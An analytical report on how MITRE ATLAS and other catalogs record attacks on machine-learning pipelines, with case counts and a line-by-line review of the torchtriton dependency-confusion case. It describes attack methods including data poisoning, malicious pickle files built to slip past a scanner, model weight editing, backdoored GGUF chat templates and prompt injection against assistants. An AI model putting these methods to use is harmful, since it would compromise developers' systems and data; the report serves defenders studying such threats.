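# Attacks on machine-learning pipelines as recorded by MITRE ATLAS, vulnerability databases and bug bounties

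## What counts as a pipeline attack, and what kinds of record exist

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers collect data, run a training program over it and save the numbers that come out. The machine-learning pipeline (ML pipeline) is the data, code, storage and computers that an organisation uses to produce a trained model, up to the model's release. A pipeline attack is a hostile act against the training data, the training code and the outside software it depends on, or the storage of data and models. The attacker alters or steals something there, or runs their own code.

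Several public catalogs record attacks of this kind or the software flaws that make them possible. One is ATLAS, the American non-profit MITRE's knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. It began as the *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, which MITRE produced in partnership with twelve industry and academic research groups. Threat modeling for a training pipeline means listing what could go wrong and deciding what to guard first, so it would help to know how often attackers target data, code or storage. This is hard to tell from the catalogs because they use the same words for different things and list flaws that nobody ever exploited alongside break-ins with real victims.

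### One model, from collection to release

Suppose an insurer wants a model to estimate repair costs from photographs of damaged cars. It trains the model on pictures from its own claims files and a large public dataset. Such datasets are often lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the pictures, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put different pictures at the old addresses. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) lists this technique as "demonstrated", meaning that someone has shown it on a realistic system. The insurer also pays an outside firm to label each photograph with a repair cost, and anyone who can change those labels can change the model without altering the pictures.

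Both of these are data poisoning. A careful attacker might make the model overprice any car with a certain bumper sticker while leaving it generally accurate. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists a less obvious use, in which an attacker plants training records and later sends the finished model many queries to extract information about its training data. Neither use requires breaking into the insurer's computers.

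The next part of the pipeline is the training code. The insurer's engineers write a little of it and import the rest, starting with a framework such as PyTorch, which depends on further packages. MITRE describes several ways to get a malicious package into that chain. An attacker can compromise a genuine package, or publish a harmful one under a name that installers will confuse with a genuine one. Language models sometimes generate code that refers to packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register those names. An attacker can also publish a harmless package, wait until enough people use it, and then release a harmful update. MITRE's example of name confusion is PyTorch's nightly build, whose dependency chain included a malicious package between 25 and 30 December 2022.

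A malicious package runs with the permissions of the engineer or training job that runs it, and a training job can usually read the data and write the model. The build system, an automated service that assembles and tests the code, fetches the same packages without supervision. An attacker whose package runs can also tamper with the training program. Kiribuchi and colleagues classify this as model poisoning, and they list a trained model that leaks its training data as one result.

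The insurer's engineers also download an existing model and tune it on their photographs. Loading a saved model often means executing code inside it. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, list malicious model files that the security firm ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and add that few such cases have any documentation. A flaw in the loading software can have the same effect. Palo Alto Networks' *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* describes one in Keras, a library for building models, that let a malformed model file run arbitrary code as soon as someone loaded it.

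All this time, the photographs, labels and half-trained versions of the model sit in cloud storage that anyone with the right key can open. An intruder with the key can copy or quietly change all of it without having to break any security.

When training ends, the insurer puts the model in a registry, which stores finished versions so that other systems can fetch the current one. The model is often packaged in a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. An attacker who can write to the registry can upload a doctored image under the existing name, and automated systems will then download it as usual. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 container registries exposed to the internet, 70 per cent of which allowed write access. It also found 1,453 AI models that an attacker could have exploited. These figures measure opportunities for attack and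 can't be used to work out how many attackers took them.

### After release

Once the insurer's customers can use the model, it faces other attacks, such as evasion and prompt injection, which are not pipeline attacks. Evasion means crafting an input that the model gets wrong, such as a photograph with a faint pattern that makes the model mistake a dent for a wreck. Prompt injection applies to models that read text. The attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Kiribuchi and colleagues make the same distinction between a training environment and an operation environment.

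Model theft counts as a pipeline attack in some cases but not others. In one ATLAS case, researchers at the company Skyld recovered models from the Google Photos app for Android. Google had already shipped those models to users' phones, so the extraction falls outside the pipeline. Copying the same files from Google's storage before release would have been a pipeline attack. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy the abilities of its Claude models. That case is also outside the pipeline because the alleged copying used only the finished product.

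The boundary between pipeline attacks and attacks on a finished model blurs when a model is repeatedly retrained on data from live use, as Kiribuchi and colleagues assume happens at many organisations. If the insurer retrains every month on the photographs that customers upload, the same doctored photograph could be evasion when it fools today's model and data poisoning when it corrupts next month's. An act counts as a pipeline attack if it interferes with the making of a model, so only the poisoning qualifies here.

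The definition used here is wider in one respect than that of Kiribuchi and colleagues. They leave out attacks through standard security holes, including model theft by unauthorised access, unless the attack also interferes with training or use. That makes sense for a guide to what is peculiar to AI. This report includes such attacks because, for somebody defending a training pipeline, the loss is just as bad when the thief used an ordinary stolen password.

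### Training data, code and storage

The things worth attacking along the way fall into three asset classes.

Training data means the examples and labels the model learns from. Code means the training program, its dependencies and the build systems that assemble them. Storage means the places that hold datasets and saved models, and the credentials that give access to them.

Attacks on data and attacks on storage are easy to confuse. Putting a poisoned picture on a lapsed domain is an attack on training data, even though the insurer's own storage works correctly throughout. An intruder who uses a stolen key to copy saved models is attacking storage. If the intruder also changes the labels, the attack belongs to both classes. Many real attacks will also span classes, since a malicious package is a good way to steal keys.

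ATLAS divides these attacks a little differently. Its entry for attacks on the AI supply chain has separate headings for hardware, AI software, data, models, container registries and the tools that AI agents use. Software corresponds roughly to code, while models and container registries belong mostly with storage. Hardware fits none of the three classes, and agent tools mostly concern systems already in use. ATLAS lists stolen credentials separately, under valid accounts, so a reader who looked only at the supply-chain headings would miss the simplest way into a data store.

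### Incidents, exercises and vulnerabilities

An incident is an attack on a real target without its consent. An exercise is an attack by researchers or a red team (testers who play the attacker) to show that the attack works. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. A single weakness can lead to all three.

Suppose a training tool called Kiln saves a checkpoint every hour. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the half-trained model that lets an interrupted run resume. When Kiln resumes a run, it executes any code in the checkpoint.

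A graduate student notices this while reading Kiln's source. She builds a checkpoint that opens the calculator on her own laptop and reports the flaw to Kiln's maintainers. It gets a number in CVE, the public numbering system for software vulnerabilities. She has shown that certain versions of Kiln have the flaw and that it lets code run, but not that a stranger could get a file into anybody's checkpoint folder. On many installations, perhaps no stranger could.

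Some months later a bank hires a red team. Starting from an ordinary employee's account, the testers discover that every employee can write to the checkpoint folder, and they leave a doctored file there. Kiln opens it overnight, and by morning they can change the labels in the bank's fraud data. This exercise proves much more than the student did, because it shows that the flaw was exploitable in at least one working organisation and gave access to something valuable. But the testers had permission and did not risk arrest, so their success is weak evidence that a criminal would think the attack worth attempting.

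Then an engineer at a third company carelessly posts a cloud key online. Somebody finds it, overwrites a checkpoint, copies the company's models and uses its processors to mine cryptocurrency. This incident has a victim who never agreed to be attacked, and it proves that at least one attacker had the motive and the means. It still doesn't show how often such attacks happen, because an incident reaches a public catalog only if somebody notices and reports it. It may also be poor evidence about Kiln. If the logs are gone, investigators may never establish whether the intruder needed the flaw or could have done everything with the key.

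Adding these records together counts one weakness three times. Keeping only the incident would also be a mistake, at least for a defender, who could have patched Kiln using the student's report. Many incidents also have no matching vulnerability. When an attacker buys an expired domain or logs in with a leaked key, no software has malfunctioned, so there is usually no flaw to give a CVE number.

ATLAS marks each case study as an incident or an exercise, and a case with a CVE number can be either, as two cases involving AI assistants already in use show. In EchoLeak, researchers at Aim Security showed that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out company data. Microsoft assigned a CVE number and fixed the problem, and MITRE reports no evidence that anyone exploited it, so the case is marked as an exercise. In July 2025, a GitHub user planted instructions in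 Amazon Q, an add-on for code editors, to delete files and cloud resources. That case also has a CVE number, but ATLAS marks it as an incident, although the planted code failed because of a syntax error and harmed no customers.

ATLAS's labels can fit a case poorly. A researcher published a poisoned add-on for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant, and sixteen people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. He used the access only to warn them. ATLAS calls the case an exercise, though nothing in the case study suggests that the sixteen people had agreed to take part.

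### The catalogs

Databases outside ATLAS define their records differently. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, whether or not there was an attacker, and its cases include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, according to the tracker that Krawczyk and colleagues cite. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, covers bias and poor performance as well as security. One of its entries concerns a model that rates a neutral sentence about where a film was shot as more or less favourable depending on the country. Because both databases include cases that aren't attacks, neither total can be used directly in a count of pipeline attacks.

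Huntr is a bug bounty programme that pays researchers for flaws they find in open-source AI software. It was formerly part of the machine-learning security community that the security company Protect AI built. In *Reporting New Threats*, Palo Alto Networks now describes Huntr as its own programme, with over 16,000 researchers. Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* exclude flaws that affect live systems such as websites, so its reports record vulnerabilities rather than attacks, even if attackers later exploited them.

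MITRE runs ATLAS and also operates the CVE catalog, as it mentioned when it launched a confidential scheme for sharing AI incidents (MITRE, 2024). It relies partly on outsiders for ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank sixteen companies, several of them banks, for their contributions and describe new procedures for the wider community to propose case studies.

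| Catalog | Who runs it | Unit of record | How an entry gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | MITRE | A case study, which tells one attack as a sequence of steps and ties each step to a technique | MITRE writes it or accepts an outside proposal, and issues updates monthly |
| CVE and advisory databases | MITRE operates CVE; public bodies and companies keep databases that build on it | One flaw in a particular piece of software | Someone reports the flaw, and the vendor or another authorised body assigns a number |
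| AVID | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | A vulnerability, or a report on a specific case of one | Contributors submit it |
| Huntr | Palo Alto Networks | One flaw in open-source AI software | A researcher submits a working demonstration, and the software's maintainers or huntr's staff validate it |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | One event of alleged harm or near-harm, often with several reports attached | Members of the community submit reports, and the database groups them by event |

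## How MITRE ATLAS selects, grades and writes up a case

ATLAS describes how each attack unfolded more fully than the other catalogs do, and MITRE publishes every case in one downloadable data file. MITRE labels 50 of the 68 cases in the July 2026 edition as exercises, though people often take ATLAS for a record of real attacks. ThreatQ's *MITRE ATLAS CDF Guide*, for example, describes it as "cataloging real-world attacks on AI". In 2024, MITRE accurately described its new cases as based on "real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises".

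### From the Threat Matrix to monthly releases

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalog of how attackers break into ordinary computer networks. In both, MITRE splits an attack into steps and gives each step a tactic and a technique. The tactic is the attacker's goal in that step, such as getting in or stealing data, and the technique is the method. When MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, it had taken 14 of the 16 tactics from ATT&CK.

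The site opened with 13 case studies, according to the launch notes, MITRE's *June 2021* (2021). All of them probably come from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, since thirteen records in the current file have creation dates between October and December 2020. The cases vary in kind. In one, 4chan users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat abuse. In several, companies tested their own systems. Microsoft's red teams attacked two Microsoft systems, and Palo Alto Networks attacked two of its own malware-detection models. One of the Palo Alto cases still contains the phrase "we built a model", presumably because MITRE kept the company's wording. In another case, researchers at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's language model GPT-2 from public information before OpenAI released the full version, without attacking anyone's system.

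MITRE added cases slowly for some years, until its Center for Threat-Informed Defense got involved. The centre runs security research with outside organisations, and its *2025 Impact Report* (2025) reports more than 50 members and data contributors. In 2024 the centre started the Secure AI project to expand ATLAS. Fifteen partners joined the first phase, including Intel, JPMorgan Chase and the AI security company HiddenLayer. Cunningham and Dotter credit the phase that ended in April 2026 with more than 20 new case studies and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Some partners also appear in the catalog as attackers, because HiddenLayer and Microsoft contributed research that became ATLAS exercises.

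During the same phase, MITRE moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so the July 2026 edition is version 2026.07. MITRE says ATT&CK still gets new content roughly every six months.

The table below shows the number of case studies over time. The October 2021 figure comes from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), and the September 2025 figure from MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The other figures after October 2021 are counts of the records in the current data file, by creation date.

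| Date | Case studies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 13 | MITRE, release notes |
| October 2021 | 15 | MITRE, release notes |
| April 2025 | 32 | MITRE, data file |
| September 2025 | 33 | MITRE, release notes |
| May 2026 | 57 | MITRE, data file |
| June 2026 | 63 | MITRE, data file |
| July 2026 | 68 | MITRE, data file |

Creation dates are an imperfect guide to when cases were announced. MITRE announced a case about hijacked Ray clusters in September 2024, but the record's creation date is March 2025. Counting by creation date still gives 33 cases for September 2025, which agrees with the release notes.

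The collection doubled in ten months, mostly because MITRE and its partners wrote up a backlog of older events. Of the 35 cases that MITRE added after September 2025, 27 describe events from that month or earlier, some from early 2024. The growth therefore can't show whether attackers became more active.

MITRE can also work quickly. Cunningham and Dotter mention a first Rapid Response Report, meant to give defenders guidance while a threat is still new. This is almost certainly the February 2026 investigation of OpenClaw, formerly called ClawdBot. The earliest of its four cases took place on 25 January. MITRE created records for all four on 6 February and published the report three days later.

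MITRE (2026) introduced the OpenClaw report as an analysis of "critical incidents", and Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, also called them incidents, but the data file lists all four as exercises. The report and the file also give very different impressions of how far a poisoned add-on spread. The file records sixteen people running it, while the report mentions more than 4,000 downloads in one hour. The figures could both be right, since the report links the downloads to flaws that made the add-on look more trustworthy than it was, and the researcher may have inflated the counter. Sixteen is therefore the better figure for counting victims.

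### What MITRE asks of a submission

MITRE's release notes *March 2022* (2022) announced a web form for outside proposals called the Case Study Builder. The contributor fills in the form, downloads the result as a structured text file and emails it to MITRE. The ATLAS team then reviews it and replies with feedback. According to MITRE's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the website also checks uploaded files against a schema, a formal list of the fields a valid case must have. The check catches a missing date but doesn't verify that the attack happened as described. The newer procedures that Cunningham and Dotter describe also cover techniques and mitigations.

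The 2022 notes set out three "considerations" for contributors, which are MITRE's acceptance criteria in all but name:

- The attack exploits a vulnerability and compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a machine-learning system.
- The target is a production or commercial system, either a cloud service or a model embedded in a product or device.
- The contributor has permission to share the information and has followed responsible disclosure, which generally means telling the vendor before the public.

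None of the three criteria requires a criminal or a victim, so a researcher who fools a commercial product and reports it properly meets them all. The criteria also don't specify how much evidence is enough, so MITRE's reviewers decide.

The second consideration suits attacks on finished models better than pipeline attacks, since neither a half-trained model in a storage bucket nor a programming library is a production system. MITRE later accepted a case about PyTorch, so it evidently does not apply the consideration strictly. It has also applied the first consideration loosely. In the LAMEHUG case, malware that investigators attributed to a Russian state-backed group used a language model to write commands for collecting files from ordinary Ukrainian computers, but nobody compromised the model itself.

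MITRE's notes for September 2025 mention one new case submitted by a user, and only one record in the file was created that month. According to that record, Norton's researchers found altered brand logos in the logs of a commercial phishing-page detector. The alterations fooled the part of the detector that looks for copied logos, but other parts flagged the pages. MITRE still classed this as an incident, as it did the failed attack on Amazon Q.

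### What an entry contains

Each entry has a title, a prose description and usually some references. Separate fields give the type (incident or exercise), the actor, the target and the date. Most incident entries list a reporter, the person or organisation that made the attack known. MITRE also records when it created and last modified each entry.

MITRE gives each case a date and a second field that records whether the date is precise to the day, month or year. Six cases are dated 1 January 2020, but five of those dates are precise only to the year, so a chart that ignored the precision field would show a misleading cluster of attacks on that day.

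An ATLAS case has no fields for the number of victims, the money lost, a CVE number, or whether the attacker went after data, code or storage. A reader has to work these out from the description and the steps.

The steps are the most useful part of an entry. Each has a short description, a technique, a tactic and a pointer to the next step. The Tay case has four steps. Users reached the chatbot through Twitter. They exploited Tay's ability to learn from its conversations, which MITRE files under supply-chain compromise of data. They repeated abusive language until it skewed what Tay learned, which MITRE files under data poisoning. Finally, Tay began abusing people unprompted. The second and third steps describe much the same conduct under different techniques, so a count of techniques will be higher than a count of attacks.

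A step can even describe something that never happened. In one exercise, Microsoft researchers extracted models from Android apps, added a backdoor and repackaged the apps. The entry includes a supply-chain step in which an attacker "would need" to get the altered app onto victims' phones. The researchers did not need to do this, but a search for supply-chain techniques returns the case along with genuine compromises.

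The same caution applies to the target field. In one exercise, the security company Zenity stole data from a customer service agent it had built itself, modelled on one at the consultancy McKinsey. This was a reasonable way to test the idea without harming anyone, but a defender can learn much less from it than from a break-in at McKinsey.

MITRE does not always choose consistently between "incident" and "exercise". Researchers at spiderSilk found that anyone could register for Clearview AI's private code repository, which contained keys to cloud storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE calls this an incident. In January 2026 the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet, accessed other people's credentials and ran commands on at least one machine. MITRE calls this an exercise, although in both cases a researcher got into a system that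 its owner had left open, and nothing in either entry suggests that the owner had agreed to a test.

### Feasible, Demonstrated and Realized

In September 2025 MITRE began grading techniques by the evidence that they work. A technique is Feasible if someone has made it work in a research or academic setting. It is Demonstrated if a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI system. It is Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

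MITRE grades techniques, not individual cases. In its OpenClaw report, for example, all four cases were exercises, but MITRE grades supply-chain compromise of AI software as Realized because of an attack on a different target.

A technique qualifies as Realized once a threat actor has used it in one real incident, and further incidents don't change the grade. The Tay affair, in which Microsoft withdrew a chatbot within a day of its launch in 2016, could by itself make data poisoning Realized. The definition doesn't require the attack to have succeeded, and it doesn't let a grade lapse with age.

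This makes the grade a poor measure of frequency. MITRE's OpenClaw report nevertheless recommends using maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood", and Cunningham and Dotter present the website's maturity filter as a way to set priorities. This approach has some merit, since a technique that criminals have used at least once is more worrying, other things being equal, than one that has worked only in a laboratory. But a Realized technique may have one known use or thousands, and a Demonstrated one may be in regular use by attackers nobody has caught. Quiet attacks such as data poisoning are the most likely to be missed.

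A broad technique can also have a higher grade than one of its sub-techniques. MITRE grades the acquisition of public AI artifacts as Realized, but grades the sub-technique of acquiring datasets as only Demonstrated. The second grade is the relevant one for someone worried about datasets.

### The torchtriton entry, line by line

ATLAS case AML.CS0015 concerns PyTorch, the framework that the insurer's engineers used. PyTorch's developers publish a test version, called the nightly build, for people who want the newest features. In December 2022 the nightly build depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own package index. Most Python software comes instead from the public Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can register an unused name. Somebody registered torchtriton there and uploaded a malicious package.

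The attack relied on how pip, Python's standard installer, chooses between sources. When an engineer installed the nightly build with pip, it checked two sources, and both now had a package named torchtriton. PyTorch explained that PyPI takes precedence, so pip fetched the attacker's package. The attacker didn't need to break into PyTorch's servers or rely on the engineer mistyping anything. Security researchers call this kind of attack dependency confusion.

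At the top of the entry, MITRE gives the type as incident, the actor as unknown and the date as 25 December 2022. It lists PyTorch as both target and reporter, which is a little misleading because the stolen files belonged to the people who installed the software. The record's creation date, 3 February 2022, is wrong, because it falls more than ten months before the attack. The two preceding cases have the same creation date, so someone may have copied it from one of them.

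MITRE divides the attack into three steps. The first is the arrival of the false package. MITRE lists its technique as supply-chain compromise of AI software and its tactic as initial access, since this is how the attacker got in.

The second step is gathering information, which ATLAS lists under the technique "Data from Local System" and the tactic of collection. The program took the machine's name, network address and current user, the system's list of user accounts, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It also took the environment variables, settings that often include passwords for cloud services, and the user's SSH keys, which can give access to other computers without a password.

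In the third step, the program sent everything out, hidden in encrypted DNS queries. MITRE files this under the technique "Exfiltration via Cyber Means", which belongs to the exfiltration tactic. DNS is the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and many firewalls let its traffic through because almost all internet software depends on it.

Only the first of these steps has much to do with machine learning. The other two would look the same in an attack on a web developer. By the definitions used here, the case is an attack on code, and it would also be an attack on storage if the thief used a stolen key to open a data store. The entry ends when the files leave the machine, so it doesn't record whether that happened.

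The entry also does not estimate how many people lost data. Counting installations would probably give too high a figure, because an engineer who installed the nightly build but never imported the triton package should have lost nothing. PyTorch pointed out that the malicious program ran only when someone imported triton, which took explicit code and was not PyTorch's default behaviour. MITRE omits this condition and writes that the attack exposed sensitive information on Linux machines with the affected versions.

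PyTorch learned of the package on the afternoon of 30 December. PyTorch (2022) told users to uninstall the affected packages immediately and switch to a newer nightly build. According to SecurityWeek, the stable version was unaffected, and the maintainers replaced the dependency with pytorch-triton. They also put a dummy package under the new name on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. MITRE mentions the renaming but not the dummy package, which is the measure other software teams could most usefully copy.

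The most important omission concerns motive. Wiz (2022), a cloud security company, records that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted all the data, but ATLAS mentions neither claim. Both deserve some suspicion, because the creator had a strong reason to make them and outsiders can't easily verify a deletion. The program also took far more data than a demonstration needed, including SSH keys, when a harmless message from each machine would have been enough.

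Even if the creator was sincere, "incident" is the right label under the definition used here, because the people who installed the package had not agreed to a test. This is hard to reconcile with MITRE classing the poisoned OpenClaw add-on, also O'Reilly's work, as an exercise. O'Reilly gave his name and did no harm, but that does not mean the users consented. The creator's motive also matters for the maturity grade, because a well-meaning researcher is not obviously a "threat actor". If the torchtriton case were the only evidence that a technique was Realized, the grade would depend on whether one believed the creator's claim.

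AVID (2023) lists the compromise under its own number, but its description matches MITRE's word for word, so it can't settle the matter. Anyone merging the two catalogs should count the attack once and treat the two entries as a single account.

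## Counting the ATLAS cases that involve training data, code or storage

Counting the pipeline attacks in ATLAS means reading every case and deciding which asset classes, if any, the attacker touched. Two careful readers could reach different totals. ATLAS also contains only 18 incidents, so one decision can change a percentage by more than five points.

### The coding rules

The count covers all 68 cases in the July 2026 data file. It uses both MITRE's description and the attack steps for the first 40 cases (AML.CS0000 to AML.CS0039) but only the descriptions for the other 28, so it could miss a pipeline attack among those 28 that appears only in a step.

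1. Each case gets a label for every asset class it touches. The label is "data" if someone adds, changes or copies the examples a model learns from. It is "code" if someone breaks into the code, corrupts it or one of its dependencies, or runs their own program where models are built. It is "storage" if someone gets into a place that holds datasets or saved models, or doctors a saved model that others will fetch. A stolen key earns the storage label only if the thief used it.
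2. MITRE's choice between "incident" and "exercise" stands, even where it looks wrong.
3. The strict count includes a case only if somebody altered part of a real organisation's pipeline, took something from it or ran code in it.
4. The broad count adds cases in which somebody prepared a trap for other developers to load. The trap can be any model, or a package, notebook or dataset of the kind used to build models. Nobody needs to have fallen for it, and the labels show what it would affect.
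5. A step that MITRE describes only as possible can't put a case in the strict count.

The last rule excludes a good deal, because MITRE's accounts of exercises often include steps that nobody carried out.

### The cases and the shares

By these rules, seven of the 68 cases are pipeline attacks in the strict sense and fifteen in the broad sense.

| Case | Type | Asset classes | Count | What happened |
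|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal (CS0002) | Incident | Data | Broad | Somebody flooded a malware-sharing site with altered copies of one ransomware program |
| Clearview AI (CS0006) | Incident | Code, storage | Strict | Researchers entered a private code repository and used keys from it to open cloud storage |
| Tay (CS0009) | Incident | Data | Strict | Users fed abuse to a chatbot that learned from its conversations |
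| Azure service (CS0010) | Exercise | Data, storage | Strict | Microsoft's red team copied a model and its training data |
| torchtriton (CS0015) | Incident | Code | Strict | A false dependency stole files from PyTorch users |
| Google Colab (CS0018) | Exercise | Code, storage | Broad | A researcher showed how a shared notebook could search a user's Google Drive for saved models |
| PoisonGPT (CS0019) | Exercise | Storage | Broad | Researchers uploaded a language model with a false fact in it |
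| Invented package (CS0022) | Exercise | Code | Broad | Researchers registered a package name that ChatGPT had made up |
| ShadowRay (CS0023) | Incident | Code | Strict | Attackers ran their own jobs on exposed AI clusters |
| Split-view poisoning (CS0025) | Exercise | Data | Broad | Researchers bought lapsed domains that appear in public datasets |
| Organization confusion (CS0027) | Exercise | Code, storage | Strict | A researcher posed as real companies on Hugging Face and received private models |
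| Exposed registries (CS0028) | Exercise | Storage | Strict | Researchers copied container images that held AI models |
| Malicious models (CS0031) | Incident | Code, storage | Broad | Somebody uploaded model files that connect to an attacker when opened |
| Poisoned GGUF templates (CS0064) | Exercise | Storage | Broad | Researchers hid instructions in model files without changing the models' weights |
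| Namespace reuse (CS0065) | Exercise | Code, storage | Broad | Researchers took over deleted account names and published malicious models under them |

The shares depend heavily on whether the denominator is all cases or incidents alone.

| | All cases (of 68) | Incidents (of 18) | Exercises (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, any class | 7 (10.3%) | 4 (22.2%) | 3 (6.0%) |
| Strict, data | 2 (2.9%) | 1 (5.6%) | 1 (2.0%) |
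| Strict, code | 4 (5.9%) | 3 (16.7%) | 1 (2.0%) |
| Strict, storage | 4 (5.9%) | 1 (5.6%) | 3 (6.0%) |
| Broad, any class | 15 (22.1%) | 6 (33.3%) | 9 (18.0%) |
| Broad, data | 4 (5.9%) | 2 (11.1%) | 2 (4.0%) |
| Broad, code | 8 (11.8%) | 4 (22.2%) | 4 (8.0%) |
| Broad, storage | 9 (13.2%) | 2 (11.1%) | 7 (14.0%) |

The class rows add up to more than the totals because six of the fifteen cases have two labels.

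Pipeline attacks make up a third of the incidents but less than a fifth of the exercises. This difference is too little evidence to conclude that criminals prefer pipelines, because it rests on six pipeline incidents from 2016 to 2025, and MITRE chose the cases in both groups. Code is the most common class among the pipeline incidents, with four of the six. Storage is the most common among the exercises, probably because researchers can find exposed storage and public model sites without breaking into anything.

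### Break-ins and thefts

ShadowRay is probably the most serious of the incidents. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many computers. Engineers submit jobs through one of its interfaces, which doesn't require a password. Ray's maintainer, Anyscale, says this was a design decision and that people should run Ray only in a safe network. But the default settings could expose a cluster to the internet, and anyone who found it could submit a job containing any code they liked.

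Researchers at the security company Oligo found that attackers had been doing this for at least seven months. They found cryptocurrency miners on the clusters and reverse shells, which are programs that connect out to an attacker and wait for commands. They also saw cloud keys, SSH keys and Hugging Face tokens. Oligo estimated the value of the compromised machines, not the losses from the attacks, at nearly a billion dollars.

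The case clearly belongs in the strict count under code. It gets no storage label because MITRE writes only that the attackers "could" collect models, data and credentials. Omitting the label probably understates the damage, since attackers who could run code on a cluster for months had little reason not to take the credentials. MITRE also doesn't separate clusters that trained models from clusters that only served finished ones, so some of the victims may fall outside the pipeline.

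Torchtriton is the other straightforward incident, but Clearview AI is harder to classify. The researchers used keys from its code repository to open its cloud storage, where they saw unreleased applications and raw video. They altered nothing, and MITRE doesn't record that they kept copies. The strict count includes the case because they took keys from one part of the company's systems and used them to enter another. Someone who counts only copying files as theft would leave it out.

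The Clearview case gets no data label. MITRE writes that adversaries "could have downloaded training data", but doesn't establish that any model was trained on the videos in those buckets.

The Azure case is easy to overlook because MITRE's title for it, "Microsoft Azure Service Disruption", doesn't mention data or storage. Microsoft's red team entered the company's network with a valid account, then found and copied the model behind an internal service, along with the model's training data. The team used the copies to work out offline which inputs would fool the model, then replayed those inputs against the live service. The final stage is ordinary evasion, but the theft that made it easier was an attack on data and storage. MITRE lists no references for the case, so an outsider can't learn much more about it.

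In the case MITRE calls organization confusion, a researcher known as threlfall_hax created Hugging Face accounts in the names of real companies. Employees took these for official accounts, asked to join and uploaded private models. Because the researcher owned the accounts, he or she could read and replace everything the employees uploaded.

The researcher then gave one model a layer that could run arbitrary code, and used it to start Sliver, an open-source tool for controlling a computer remotely. Sliver ran under the name training.bin to look like a training job, and the model still worked normally. Sliver gave the researcher access to the victim's environment, including its notebooks. MITRE calls the case an exercise, although nothing in its account suggests that the employees knew about a test. If it were counted as an incident, the strict share of incidents would rise from 4 of 18 to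 5 of 19, or 26.3 per cent.

The last strict case is "AI Model Tampering via Supply Chain Attack", in which Trend Micro's researchers downloaded more than 20,000 container images, several terabytes in all, from registries that should have been private. About half of the models inside were in ONNX, a common format for moving models between programs. The case belongs in the strict count, under storage, because the researchers copied the images. MITRE's title is misleading, since they didn't tamper with anything. Tampering would have been easy wherever a registry allowed write access, but MITRE describes it only as something an adversary could do. Many of the models were presumably in service already, so this is a less clear example of a pipeline attack than the theft of training data in the Azure case.

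### Traps for other developers

The eight cases that appear only in the broad count involve opportunities for harm. In most of them, somebody left a harmful or potentially harmful item where developers might pick it up.

The malicious models on Hugging Face are the only trap here that an unknown attacker certainly built to do harm. They were saved as pickle files, a standard Python format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and a computer follows them as it loads the file, including any that an attacker has added.

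Hugging Face scanned uploads with Picklescan, a tool that worked only on files it could load completely. The attacker apparently broke the files on purpose, at a point after the harmful instructions. Anyone who opened one would run the instructions before loading failed, but Picklescan flagged nothing. ReversingLabs found two such models, each of which opened a reverse shell to a fixed internet address. Hugging Face removed them and changed the scanner.

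MITRE names no victim, and the files did not imitate any popular model. It's quite possible that hardly anyone except the researchers opened them. MITRE labels the case an incident, but there is no evidence that the files reached a pipeline, so the strict count excludes it.

Namespace reuse is more promising for an attacker because the victim doesn't have to choose an unfamiliar model. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the author's account name and the model's name. If the author deletes the account, somebody else can register the same account name and put a different model at the old address. Programs that still refer to the address will fetch the replacement unless they specify an exact version.

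Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, tried this on the model catalogs of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Its replacement models ran code in the environments where the services deployed them. Deployment comes after release, so the case doesn't meet the strict rule, but the same method should work against a training job that starts from a downloaded model. Unit 42 also found reusable addresses in open-source code and example notebooks, which engineers often copy without checking.

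PoisonGPT changed a model's output without adding any harmful program. Researchers at Mithril Security used an editing method called ROME to alter the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open language model, so that its output named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They uploaded the edited model under the original's name with one letter missing. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, was within 0.1 per cent of the original's. MITRE takes this as a sign that such a change is difficult to detect, though a test of toxic language was unlikely to reveal a factual error about the moon landing. Hugging Face disabled the copy after the researchers disclosed the edit.

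In a later case, researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu altered a model's chat template and left its weights unchanged. The template arranges the user's message and other text before the model receives them, and the GGUF file format packages it with the model. The researchers' version added hidden instructions when particular words or situations came up. The method worked on eighteen models from seven families, and in some tests it made the model put the attacker's code into software it was writing.

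This case fits poorly even in the broad count because the attack takes effect only when somebody uses a finished model. The count includes it because a developer who downloads the file receives a doctored model, as with PoisonGPT. Leaving it out would lower the broad total to 14 of 68, or 20.6 per cent.

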